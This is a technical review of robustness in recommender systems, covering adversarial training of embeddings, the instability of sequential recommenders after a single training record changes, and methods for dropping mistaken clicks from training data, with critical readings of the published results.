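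The improvement was smaller for models with short embeddings, which have less capacity to overfit. APR with 32 numbers per embedding beat BPR with 64 on all three datasets. Like Feng and colleagues' method for stocks, APR seems to work largely by reducing overfitting.

The next table shows how much worst-case noise lowered each model's NDCG.

| Dataset | Training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
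| Yelp | BPR | 22.1% | 42.7% | 63.8% |
| Yelp | APR | 4.7% | 12.5% | 31.0% |
| Pinterest | BPR | 9.5% | 25.1% | 55.7% |
| Pinterest | APR | 2.6% | 7.2% | 23.4% |
| Gowalla | BPR | 26.3% | 53.0% | 78.0% |
| Gowalla | APR | 2.9% | 13.2% | 29.2% |

Some of this robustness may come from longer embeddings. If every embedding doubles in length, all scores quadruple and no ranking changes, but noise of length ε does only as much harm as noise of length ε/2 did before. He and colleagues found that APR lengthened the embeddings, so noise of a fixed length ε was smaller relative to them. They point out that the gain in accuracy can't come from scaling, because scaling alone doesn't change rankings.

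A weak baseline could also have inflated the accuracy gain. *Revisiting BPR* (2024) found that popular open-source versions of BPR differ from the original, and that a carefully tuned BPR performs much better than they do. On a large music dataset, tuned BPR beat a well-known neural recommender by 10%. He et al. tuned the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters but kept the embedding size at 64.

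### Noise in parameters is not noise in data

No user can add a worst-case perturbation to every embedding in a recommender. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations* suggests that parameters may shift when the system adds new users or products and updates the model, and says that its experiment doesn't represent an intruder who edits the model. A model update moves embeddings, but nothing makes it move them all in the most harmful direction, so the worst-case figures are a poor guide to its effects.

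Evidence is mixed on whether robustness to parameter noise carries over to altered data. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, trained matrix factorisation models on data containing fake accounts that promoted certain items. Compared with ordinary training, APR reduced the promoted items' exposure in seven of eleven tests and increased it in the other four.

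### Perturbations computed in many steps

APR trains against a one-step perturbation, so it may fail against stronger many-step ones. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations* tested this on songs from LastFM and films from MovieLens. The table shows the fall in NDCG for the top ten items with ε = 0.5. The many-step figures are averages over attacks with different numbers of steps.

| Data | Training | One step | Many steps |
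|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | BPR | 40% | 95% |
| Songs | APR | 11% | 58% |
| Films | BPR | 18% | 61% |
| Films | APR | 9% | 50% |

On songs, 25 steps were enough to make the BPR model's recommendations about as bad as random ones. APR still reduced the loss but no longer kept it small.

However, the two attacks probably didn't have the same size limit. According to the published formulas, the one-step attack limits the Euclidean length of the noise to 0.5, while the many-step attack lets each number in an embedding change by up to 0.5. For an embedding of 64 numbers, that allows noise with a length of up to 4. Each step had a length of ε/4, or 0.125, so 25 steps could add up to a length of about 3.1, which is about six times the one-step limit.

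The same problem affects the paper's claim that many-step noise does equal harm at a fifth of the size. When ε = 0.1, many-step noise can reach a length of 0.625 (25 steps of 0.025), more than the 0.5 allowed to the one-step attack. If the code follows the formulas, we still don't know how well APR withstands many-step noise of the same length as one-step noise.

### A shift towards popular items

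Anelli and colleagues raise a different objection, about the recommendations APR makes when there is no noise. In their Amazon data, the most popular fifth of items received 57% of the interactions. BPR trains on pairs of items, taking one from these interactions and drawing the other uniformly at random from the catalogue. A typical popular item is therefore the chosen item almost three times as often as it is the randomly drawn one, while a typical less popular item is the chosen item only about half as often as it is the drawn one. As a result, training keeps raising the scores of popular items and lowering those of the rest. Under BPR this effect weakens as the updates shrink, but APR strengthens it again.

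On the Amazon data, APR raised NDCG for the top 50 items by 4.6%. But the less popular 80% of items fell from 35.4% to 28.3% of recommendations, and the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user fell from 99.4% to 90.6%. On a small set of film ratings, the less popular items' share fell only from 28.9% to 28.4%, and catalogue coverage didn't change.

The APR models in this comparison trained for twice as many epochs as the BPR models, so longer training might have caused the shift. The multi-step study, in which both trained for 2,000 epochs, is evidence against this. In that study, users' top-ten lists contained 6,220 different songs with BPR and 3,847 with APR, and 2,247 different films with BPR and 1,486 with APR.

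Part of APR's accuracy gain may come from this narrowing. The held-out items that tests count as correct tend to be popular, so a model can improve its score by recommending popular items to more people.

### Flat minima and a cheaper method

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, offer an explanation of why APR improves accuracy. They found that the ordinary loss could be dropped from APR with no significant change in results. What remains is the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters, which equals

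ordinary loss + (highest nearby loss − ordinary loss).

The bracketed term measures how sharply the loss rises around the current parameters, and for small ρ it is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. Training therefore favours a flat minimum, where small parameter changes barely affect the loss. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that bounds the loss on new data by the highest training loss at nearby parameters plus a term that grows with the length of the parameter vector. The theorem makes it plausible that flatness caused the gain, but doesn't prove it.

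Computing the perturbation nearly doubles the training time. The same researchers' faster method, SharpCF, skips this step. It penalises the squared difference between each chosen item's current score and its score three epochs earlier, which slows the approach to a sharp minimum. The penalty is zero for any model that has stopped changing, whether or not it settled at a flat minimum.

Chen and colleagues also reran APR against BPR, averaging the results over five runs. The table shows NDCG for the top 20 items and seconds per epoch.

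| Dataset | BPR | APR | SharpCF | BPR time | APR time | SharpCF time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.395 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
| Gowalla | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.159 | 28.3 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Yelp | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.061 | 45.8 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| Amazon books | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 127.8 | 230.1 | 128.9 |

APR's gain over BPR ranged from 5% on MovieLens to 15% on Amazon books, so the original accuracy result held up. SharpCF's lead over APR is less certain, because APR had the higher NDCG on both Gowalla and Yelp when Zhang and colleagues compared the two on clean data.

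### A different noise limit for each user or item

Zhang and colleagues proved that one epoch of adversarial training reduces error more than one epoch of ordinary training in a simplified recommender with a single item that each user either likes or dislikes. Part of that advantage comes from larger training steps. Even without noise (ε = 0), the added loss term, weighted by λ, repeats the ordinary loss and makes each step 1 + λ times as large, as a higher learning rate would.

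The more useful result is that the safe amount of noise depends on the length of the user's embedding. APR's single limit can be too large for a user with a short embedding and needlessly small for one with a long embedding. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each user a limit of

ρ × σ((length − average length)/average length).

A user with an embedding of average length gets a limit of 0.5ρ, and one with twice that length gets 0.73ρ. On clean Gowalla data, recall for the top 20 (the share of each user's held-out items that appear in the list) was 11.35% with ordinary training, 13.06% with APR and 13.48% with individual limits. On a news dataset, APR barely raised recall (from 1.20% to 1.22%), while individual limits raised it to 1.30%. The ordinary Gowalla model's NDCG was higher after three of the four fake-account attacks than on clean data, which raises doubts about how well the baseline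 was trained.

*DrEM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces worst-case noise with random noise of a realistic size. It studies a short-video service where one model predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on or follow each video, and a second model ranks the videos from those predictions. Because the predictions can already be slightly wrong, the method adds noise to them and doesn't need to perturb embeddings. It estimates the typical error for each video by comparing predictions with what users did, then draws Gaussian noise of that size during training. The ranking model learns to keep two videos in the same order unless the noise reverses the order of their predictions. *DrEM* reports gains in live tests on users, but the method also corrects for errors in the training labels, so those gains don't measure the effect of the noise alone.

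### Deeper models and item images

Matrix factorisation has only one layer of learned numbers to perturb, but a deep recommender has several. The collaborative autoencoder, for example, compresses a user's whole history into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the history from that list. Anelli and colleagues cite work that found the same fragility in this model as in matrix factorisation. Huang and colleagues mention RAT, a method that adds noise to the outputs of hidden layers. A single limit on noise size for all layers would make little sense, because later layers can stretch a change. If a layer triples changes in one direction, noise of length 0.1 in that direction before the layer has the same effect as noise of length 0.3 after it.

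Some recommenders take product photos as input, and these can change slightly. *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2018) studied VBPR, which adds a visual part to the matrix factorisation score. An image network turns each photo into a list of features, and the recommender learns how to match these to users. In one example, a picture the user had chosen ranked above three others until pixel changes too small to notice moved it below them.

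Tang and colleagues then trained the recommender on perturbed image features rather than perturbed pixels. Training on perturbed pixels would require computing a gradient through the whole image network at every update, and retraining that network on sparse click data could make it overfit. Their method, AMR, therefore leaves the image network as fragile as before and only trains the recommender to tolerate errors in that network's output. Even so, an epoch took about three times as long as in ordinary training.

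Worst-case noise with ε = 0.1 lowered NDCG on Amazon clothing by 30.4% for VBPR and 5.3% for AMR, and on Pinterest by 11.9% and 6.2%, respectively. These tests appear to have perturbed the image features directly, so they don't show how AMR would handle an altered photo.

AMR also improved recommendations without noise, by an average of 7.7% on Pinterest and 5.1% on Amazon. On Pinterest, the improvement was mostly for new items with no past interactions, which the model can judge only by their pictures. The top-ten hit ratio rose by 74% for these items and by 6.2% for the others. Tang and colleagues say that training on random noise works less well, but the figure they cite shows only that random noise does less harm than adversarial noise to an already trained VBPR model. Testing their claim would require comparing AMR with a model trained on random feature noise of the same length.

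Sellers have a motive to alter a product's photo and description so that more people see it. Xian, Yang and Yu (*Band Together*, 2026) perturbed the image and text features of products with at most five interactions, and these products appeared substantially more often in users' top 50 recommendations. The image and text perturbations partly worked against each other, because different groups of users determined the best direction for each. Xian and colleagues strengthened the attack by adding a term that increases the alignment between image and text gradients, then trained the recommender against it, treating every item as a possible target.

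They report much better resistance to promotion but some loss of ordinary accuracy, whereas APR and AMR improved both. They also assume an attacker who knows the whole model and can set the features directly. A real seller can change only an item's picture and text, and there may be no photo that produces the features the attack requires.

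## Recommenders retrained after one interaction changes

An error in a click log can change a model's parameters only through training, whereas noise in embeddings alters them directly. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of changing one record, which is about the smallest error a log can contain. They used sequential recommenders, which take a user's past actions in order and rank every item by how likely the user is to choose it next.

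The researchers trained each model twice, from the same starting values and with the same random seed (the number that fixes every random choice in training). Before the second run, they deleted one training interaction, inserted one, or replaced the item in one. Without that change, the two models would have been identical. The researchers compared the two models' recommendation lists for every test interaction.

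### Measuring how alike two lists are

Top-10 Jaccard similarity is the number of items that appear in both top-10 lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two lists that share five items score 5/15, or 0.33.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also takes account of order. At each depth *d*, it takes the share of the top *d* items that the lists have in common, and then adds up these shares with weights that shrink down the list:

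RBO = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d*−1) × (items shared in the top *d*)/*d*.

For the lists A, B, C, D and B, A, C, E, the shares of items in common at depths one to four are 0, 1, 1 and 0.75, and their plain average is 0.69. The Jaccard similarity of the full lists is 3/5, or 0.6.

With *p* at its usual value of 0.9, short lists can never score 1, and even two identical lists of 20 items score only 0.88. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* and divide each score by the highest possible score for that list length.

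Oh and colleagues say that two randomly shuffled lists score about 0.5, but with *p* = 0.9, shuffled lists of 5,597 items would score about 0.002. A plain average over all depths does give 0.5, so the published scores probably weight every depth equally. If so, a score of 0.5 means the two lists are unrelated, and nearly all of the score comes from depths that users never see.

### How CASPER picks a record

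To find the most disruptive deletion by trial and error, the researchers would have had to retrain the model once for each of about 170,000 records in one of their smaller datasets. Their method, CASPER, instead estimates how many later records each one could influence. It draws an arrow from every interaction to the same user's next interaction, and another to the next interaction with the same item. It then counts the interactions that can be reached by following the arrows. Here is a toy log of visits, in order of time:

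| Visit | User and place | Arrows to | Later visits reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, café | 3 and 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Ben, park | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Ben, café | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Cleo, café | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | Ana, museum | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | Cleo, museum | none | 0 |

CASPER would change visit 1. It bases this choice on the structure of the data and does not use the model's parameters or gradient, so other choices may be more harmful.

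### One deleted check-in

The most detailed results are for a dataset of 192,602 check-ins by 2,106 users of Foursquare, a check-in service. The table shows the average RBO between the recommendation lists before and after one interaction is deleted. LatentCross is a recurrent network like the LSTM, JODIE uses two linked recurrent networks to update user and item embeddings, and TiSASRec weighs past items by their position and timing.

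| Deleted check-in | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 0.780 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.934 |
| A random user's first | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| A random user's last | 0.776 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.961 |
| Chosen by CASPER | 0.771 | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.666 |

LatentCross was the most stable model when the deleted interaction was chosen at random and the least stable when CASPER chose it. If 0.5 is the score for unrelated lists, LatentCross kept 87% of the possible agreement under random deletion and 33% under CASPER's. When CASPER instead replaced the place in the chosen check-in with the least popular place, the score fell to 0.519, almost the same as for shuffled lists.

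Deleting a random record harmed the LSTM nearly as much as deleting a deliberately chosen one, so we can't assume that retrained recommenders tolerate random noise as many image classifiers and price predictors do.

Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to how much history each model uses. The LSTM and TiSASRec used only each user's latest 50 interactions, while the average user had about 80 in the training data. CASPER therefore couldn't use the oldest records, which can affect the most later interactions.

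Changes to early records disrupt LatentCross the most, probably because it trains on the data in chronological order, so an early change affects more of the later updates. Deleting a record also shifts every later record by one place, which could make early deletions more disruptive by changing which records the model processes together. This shift can't fully explain the pattern, because early replacements were also the most disruptive, and replacing a record shifts nothing.

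CASPER may not need its graph. Deleting the oldest record in the whole dataset might work as well, but none of the comparison methods did this. For JODIE, a method adapted from a fake-user attack lowered the score more than CASPER did, to 0.719.

### Same accuracy, different lists

Average accuracy barely changed. Oh and colleagues measured it by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gave the item the user chose next. After a random deletion, the LSTM's MRR fell from 0.8250 to 0.8241, and no model's MRR changed by more than 0.001.

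Like NDCG, MRR stays the same when irrelevant items swap places. Training rewards a model only for ranking the next item highly, so the other items can change places when the model is retrained.

With LatentCross on both Foursquare and the LastFM music data, CASPER's deletion changed the top tens most for the fifth of users with the lowest MRR, who were already receiving the poorest recommendations. The model probably gives many items similar scores for these users, so small changes in its parameters can reorder them.

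### Is one record worse than a new seed?

With a fixed seed, the difference between the lists must come from the deletion. But the deleted record may not have contained anything important, because almost any change can make training produce a different model.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one starting weight by the smallest amount a computer can store made trained networks vary about as much as any other source of randomness did. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) repeated the test on image classifiers by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After long training, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of training data had a similar effect.

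The timing of a change also matters when training image classifiers. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that a tiny change at the start of training reliably made two networks diverge, but the same change 0.5% of the way through had much less effect. Wider networks and a slower start to learning reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. Oh and colleagues trained for up to 50 passes through the data, so the first pass was at least 2% of training. Whether a record came early or late in that pass could therefore have made a large difference, as it did for LatentCross.

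The LSTM's results look more like Jordan's. All seven ways of choosing a deletion gave scores between 0.771 and 0.788, which may mean that any disturbance is enough to produce most of the possible divergence. The experiment had no control pair of LSTMs trained on identical data with different seeds. If such a pair also scored about 0.78, the deleted record would have mattered only because removing it disturbed training.

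Betello and colleagues ran this control on two other sequential recommenders, SASRec and GRU4Rec. Changing only the seed usually altered accuracy by less than 1%, but the Jaccard similarity between the top-20 lists ranged from 0.08 to 0.57. The lowest value was for GRU4Rec on Foursquare data from New York, where the two lists shared only about three of their 20 items.

They then kept the seed fixed and removed ten interactions from every user's training history. The table shows the Jaccard similarity between the new top-20 lists and the original ones.

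| Change | GRU4Rec, New York check-ins | SASRec, film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| New seed only | 0.083 | 0.569 |
| First ten removed | 0.075 | 0.368 |
| Middle ten removed | 0.074 | 0.356 |
| Last ten removed | 0.062 | 0.106 |

In the New York data, removing about 5% of all check-ins from the start of users' histories changed the recommendation lists hardly more than a new random seed did. For films, the missing data clearly had an effect beyond that of a new seed.

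Removing every user's last ten interactions had the largest effect, cutting NDCG by 56% on the film data, because it takes away information about current tastes. This is compatible with the finding that early records matter most when only one is deleted. Deleting one record out of nearly 200,000 removes almost no information, so its effect depends mainly on how it disturbs training.

Accuracy can vary substantially with the random seed. *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023) reports that one method's MRR ranged from 0.159 to 0.250 in a search over many seeds.

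### The same problem in credit and share prices

Financial models can also differ because of arbitrary settings. In a Bank of England staff working paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) trained networks that differed in settings such as seed, size and learning rate. The tasks included predicting which of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan would default and predicting returns on 75 large UK-listed shares. They estimated how much each input contributed to each network's predictions, and they call these estimates the model's explanation.

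They conclude that the networks made similar predictions, but the explanations for those predictions differed. In the credit networks, the customer's latest repayment status was the most important input in 34% of models and the least important in another 34%. The second figure may be misleading if the ranking treated a strong negative effect as a small one.

Changing only the seed had a more mixed effect. Kumar and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair of networks from 0 for the least similar pair to 100 for the most similar. A different seed lowered the similarity of credit predictions by 8.3 points and that of explanations by 3.9. For LSTMs predicting share returns before the 2008 crisis, similarity fell by 3.9 points for predictions and 6.4 for explanations. Predictions and explanations were scored on separate scales, so these figures don't show which varied more in absolute terms.

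The credit networks' equal accuracy is also weak evidence that they were equally good. They scored about 78% to 80%, but 77.9% of the customers were good risks, so a program that approved everybody would have done almost as well.

Logistic regression, a simpler model, gave consistent explanations whichever fitting method the researchers used. Its loss has a single lowest point, so different methods reach the same solution. A deep network's loss has many low points, and a small disturbance can change which one training reaches.

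### FINEST: training a model to keep its ranking

Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024), in *FINEST*, propose a remedy that starts from a finished recommender and trains it further:

1. Record the model's ranking for every training example, as a reference.
2. In each pass through the data, delete, replace or insert a random 1% of interactions.
3. Train the model to predict the next item from the altered data.
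4. Add a penalty when the top items in the reference change order, or when items from just below them score too highly.

Suppose the reference ranks the café directly above the museum, and the required gap between their scores is 0.1. Scores of 2.00 and 1.95 incur a penalty of 0.05, because the gap is 0.05 too small. Scores of 2.00 and 1.80 incur no penalty, because the gap is larger than required.

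The tests on Foursquare deleted 0.1% of the training interactions, about 170 check-ins, instead of a single interaction. BERT4Rec is a transformer that learns by filling in hidden items in a user's history.

| Model | Deletion | RBO, before and after FINEST | Top-10 Jaccard, before and after FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiSASRec | random | 0.768 → 0.937 | 0.273 → 0.651 |
| TiSASRec | CASPER | 0.779 → 0.937 | 0.284 → 0.650 |
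| BERT4Rec | random | 0.795 → 0.882 | 0.354 → 0.508 |
| BERT4Rec | CASPER | 0.796 → 0.879 | 0.357 → 0.506 |
| LSTM | random | 0.710 → 0.845 | 0.168 → 0.412 |
| LSTM | CASPER | 0.646 → 0.736 | 0.114 → 0.217 |

With the improvement, about eight of TiSASRec's ten recommendations stayed the same under random deletion, instead of about four. The LSTM still lost more than half of its top ten under CASPER. The test did not include LatentCross, which had been the model most affected by a chosen deletion.

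The LSTM's starting scores are lower here than after a single deletion, so one deletion may not have produced the full divergence. But these models trained for up to twice as many passes, which could explain the drop.

Accuracy didn't fall. On LastFM, MRR rose by about 0.01 for all three models. Removing the ranking penalty from BERT4Rec's training eliminated most of the stability gain but left most of the accuracy gain.

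The method needs about 50 extra passes through the data. It took 6.6 hours on 10 million film ratings and 9.7 hours on 7.8 million records from the games shop Steam. Altering more of the data or strengthening the penalty too much lowers accuracy.

A less visible drawback is that the penalty pulls the new model's lists toward the old model's, including any mistakes in them. Some lists should change, such as when a new user has made only three choices and one of them is corrected. The 2024 paper acknowledges that FINEST doesn't distinguish such cases.

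### When an unstable list matters

If hundreds of films would suit a viewer equally well, it makes little difference which ten the system recommends. Oh and colleagues' strongest example is a medical system that might recommend a different treatment to one patient because somebody mistyped another patient's record. Average accuracy could stay the same even as the advice to that patient became arbitrary. Oh and colleagues suggest that perhaps nobody should follow such a recommendation.

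Instability is less useful to an attacker than the CASPER results might suggest, because CASPER can scramble recommendation lists without being able to steer them towards a particular product, and outsiders can rarely edit the oldest records in a company's log. Retraining with new data and a new seed will also change many lists even without an attack.

It is a practical problem for developers, though. Suppose a developer adds a feature, retrains the model, and finds that half of each user's top ten recommendations have changed. Without also retraining the old version with another seed, the developer can't tell how much of the change comes from the feature.

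*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes checking individual predictions by storing a few equally accurate models and measuring how often their predictions for the same person conflict. A clinic could do this with five recommenders trained from different seeds. If all five rank the same treatment first, the seed probably didn't determine the recommendation. If they split three to two, a doctor should see both treatments and how many models chose each.

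## Recommenders trained on mistaken clicks

Changing one record in a training log can reorder a user's recommendations but hardly affects average accuracy. Real logs contain thousands of wrong records, which together lower accuracy. Such a record is usually called a false positive, which is a click or purchase that counts as a sign of interest even though the user didn't like the item.

### Why the mistakes have a pattern

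A click shows that something about an item caught the user's attention, but the user may not like what they find. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of online news in which more than half of clicks didn't reflect readers' preferences.

Accidental taps may be close to random, but clickbait and position bias lead many users to make the same mistakes. *ANCHOR* (2026) also lists curiosity and herd behaviour as causes of mistaken clicks. Herd behaviour can reinforce itself, because each mistaken click makes an item look more popular to the next user. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (2025) reports that some users and some items produce less reliable records than others. These patterns can all arise without an attacker, though fake accounts can also create patterned errors deliberately.

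Suppose a news site with 10,000 articles logs 10,000 mistaken clicks. If the clicks are spread at random, each article gets about one, and no article gets much of an advantage over the others. If misleading headlines draw all the clicks to 20 articles, those articles get an average of 500 each. A recommender trained on that log will recommend the 20 articles more often, which brings in more mistaken clicks.

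A non-click is also ambiguous, because the user may never have seen the item. Wang and colleagues focus on false positives because clicks are much scarcer than non-clicks, so a mistaken click does more harm.

### Random and consistent label errors

The most direct comparison of random and consistent errors in training data uses image labels, not clicks. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) with some of the labels wrong. In the random condition, a wrong label could be any other class. In the consistent condition, each class had one fixed wrong label, so every mislabelled cat was labelled a deer. They trained longer when there were more errors, so that every network saw the same number of correct labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

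| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, consistent | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 94.17 | 78.96 | 75.54 |
| 9% | 95.11 | 94.15 | 77.33 | 75.83 |
| 23% | 90.18 | 91.28 | 67.68 | 74.05 |
| 33% | 89.19 | 87.99 | 63.71 | 62.44 |
| 50% | 85.35 | 40.72 | 61.65 | 33.39 |

Peng and Jin attribute the difference at 50% to how gradients add up. Each training example pulls the model's parameters in some direction. The combined pull of *n* examples is *n* times as strong as one if they all pull the same way, but only about √*n* times as strong if they pull in unrelated directions, because most of the pull cancels.

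Peng and Jin tested this on an untrained GPT-2 language model, with half of the target words replaced at random. Gradients from correct examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, and those from wrong examples 0.001. Doubling the batch from four examples to eight increased the size of the summed gradient by 88% for correct examples and 45% for wrong ones. Unrelated gradients would give an increase of about 41%, a factor of √2. Peng and Jin didn't measure the gradients of consistent errors, but these should reinforce one another much as those of correct examples do.

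The table doesn't show that consistent errors are generally worse than random ones. With a third of the labels wrong, consistent errors did only about one point more harm, and with 23% wrong they did less. The two sets of runs differ by up to 3.4 points even without errors, so small gaps mean little. When a third of the cats are labeled "deer", most are still labeled "cat", but at 50% the two labels tie, which explains the collapse there. Random errors at that rate give each of the nine wrong labels only 5.6% of the cats.

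A recommender probably tolerates a smaller share of wrong labels than Peng and Jin's network. It ranks thousands of items, many with similar scores, so false clicks can move an item up the list long before they outnumber the genuine ones. Peng and Jin also seem to have redrawn the label errors throughout training, which would eventually have given the network the right label for nearly every image, whereas a mistaken click stays in the log. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), another study of image labels, considers errors that depend on the individual image more realistic than errors that depend only on its class.

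### Dropping the clicks that fit worst

Wang and colleagues tried to identify false positives from clicks alone. They tested their method on three datasets in which users' later behaviour suggests whether they were satisfied.

| Dataset | Interactions | Counted as a false positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa (Norwegian news) | 419,491 | reader left within 10 seconds | 59% |
| Amazon books | 2,714,021 | rating below 3 out of 5 | 7% |
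| Yelp | 1,672,520 | rating below 3 out of 5 | 16% |

These rules are sensible but rough. Someone can read a short news item in eight seconds, and a reader who gives one fantasy novel two stars may still like fantasy.

*Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021), which extends an earlier paper by the same researchers and revises some of its results, compares training with and without false positives. It uses NeuMF, a version of matrix factorisation with extra neural layers, and removes false positives from the test data in both cases. Removing them from the training data as well raised recall for the top 20 from 31.6% to 40.4% on Adressa and from 2.65% to 2.93% on Amazon books.

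When NeuMF trained on all clicks, including false positives, the false positives had clearly higher losses than genuine clicks early on. By the end, the losses were about equal because the network had memorised both. Wang and colleagues suggest that false positives are harder to fit because they resemble the items a user ignored. Their method, adaptive denoising training, uses the early difference in loss to identify likely false positives.

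Let *ŷ* be the predicted probability that a user clicks an item. The ordinary loss is −ln *ŷ* for a click and −ln(1 − *ŷ*) for an unclicked item drawn for comparison. The truncated version is

- 0, if the record is a click and its ordinary loss exceeds a threshold τ;
- the ordinary loss otherwise.

The method sets τ at each training step *T* so that it drops a share

ε(*T*) = min(α*T*, ε_max)

of the batch. The share starts at zero, because an untrained model's losses carry no information, then rises steadily to the limit ε_max. The alternative is to keep every record and multiply its ordinary loss by a weight:

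*ŷ*^β for a click, and (1 − *ŷ*)^β for an unclicked item.

Here is a batch of five interactions, with β = 0.25. With α = 0.00002 and ε_max = 0.2, the drop rate reaches one record in five at step 10,000.

| Article | Clicked? | *ŷ* | Ordinary loss | Truncated loss | Weight | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| B | yes | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
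| C | yes | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.42 |
| D | no | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| E | no | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Truncation removes C, the click with the highest loss. E stays even though its loss is higher than B's, because the rule drops only clicks and E is not a click. C can return in a later pass if its loss falls.

C still has considerable influence after reweighting. If *ŷ* comes from a sigmoid function, a click pushes its own score up with a strength of 1 − *ŷ*, so C pushes 2.4 times as hard as B without the weights and still pushes 1.3 times as hard with them. The gradient calculation treats each weight as a constant because otherwise, with β = 0.25, training could reduce the loss on any click scored below 0.018 by lowering its score further.

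### Large gains, but not where mistakes were most common

The next table shows recall in per cent for the top 20 recommendations on Adressa and the top 100 on the other datasets. CDAE is a collaborative autoencoder that trains on users' histories with random noise added.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary | Truncated | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa | NeuMF | 31.59 | 31.06 | 31.85 |
| Adressa | CDAE | 32.08 | 32.20 | 31.64 |
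| Amazon books | NeuMF | 8.29 | 11.58 | 10.18 |
| Amazon books | CDAE | 15.07 | 16.45 | 15.60 |
| Yelp | NeuMF | 12.26 | 13.96 | 13.04 |
| Yelp | CDAE | 17.32 | 18.06 | 18.01 |

Both methods helped on books and Yelp, and truncation usually helped more. Neither made much difference on Adressa, where 59% of the clicks were false positives. The 2020 version reported that truncation raised NeuMF's top-three recall on Adressa by 29%, from 10.94% to 14.16%. In the extended version, NeuMF also scored 14.16% with ordinary training, so the earlier gain came from a weak baseline. The choice of model mattered more than the denoising, since CDAE with ordinary training beat NeuMF with either method on books and Yelp.

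The gains may not have come from removing mistakes. In a test on Amazon books with GMF, a simpler relative of NeuMF, truncation discarded nearly half of the false positives, but only about 10% of the records it discarded were false positives. If both figures describe the same stage of training, truncation also discarded about a third of the genuine purchases.

Removing every false positive from the book data raised NeuMF's top-20 recall by about 11%, while truncation raised its top-100 recall by 40%. The difference in list length probably can't explain so large a gap. Truncation may work mainly by reducing overfitting, as adversarial training of embeddings seems to do.

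### When a high loss marks a real preference

The main objection to this method is that a click can fit badly because the user has an unusual taste. Suppose a football fan also reads articles about beekeeping, which few other users do. The model has few examples of this interest to learn from, so the beekeeping clicks keep a high loss and the rule may drop them. If thousands of people click on an article because of a misleading headline, those clicks are much easier to fit, since the model only has to score that article highly for everybody. The rule could therefore keep them even though they are mistakes.

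Wang and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that the developer controls through ε_max. In their tests, limits between 10% and 30% worked best, and accuracy fell sharply above 40%. They also found gains for both active and inactive users, but they grouped users by number of clicks, so this result doesn't show what happened to people with unusual tastes.

A company that has some reliable ratings can use them to help choose which purchases to drop from training. Wang and colleagues trained GMF first on a small set of book purchases known to have satisfied the buyer, then on all purchases with truncation. This raised top-100 recall to 11.59%, from 11.13% with truncation alone. With ordinary training in place of truncation, starting on the small set gave 9.54%, hardly better than the 9.49% without it, so the small set was useful mainly for improving the choice of what to drop.

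Gao, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Guided Learning to Denoise for Robust Recommendation*, have the model choose its own trusted set, with no outside verification:

1. Train normally and record which clicks the model has "memorised", meaning that the item has ranked near the top of the user's list in most recent passes through the data.
2. Estimate the share of false positives from the distribution of losses. If it is 15% of 100,000 clicks, stop collecting at 85,000 memorised clicks.
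3. Train a small second network to turn each click's loss into a weight, adjusting it so that the recommender fits the memorised clicks better.
4. Train another network to choose which memorised clicks to rely on, since some of them are mistakes too.

NeuMF's top-20 recall on the MovieLens film data was 26.87% with ordinary training, 28.21% with truncation and 28.44% with this method. On Yelp, it was 3.93%, 3.96% and 4.69%. The gain on Yelp was much smaller with LightGCN, a stronger model that passes information between linked users and items, where recall rose only from 9.12% to 9.18%. The Adressa results are doubtful because the published figures for ordinary NeuMF and CDAE match those of Wang and colleagues with the two models' names swapped.

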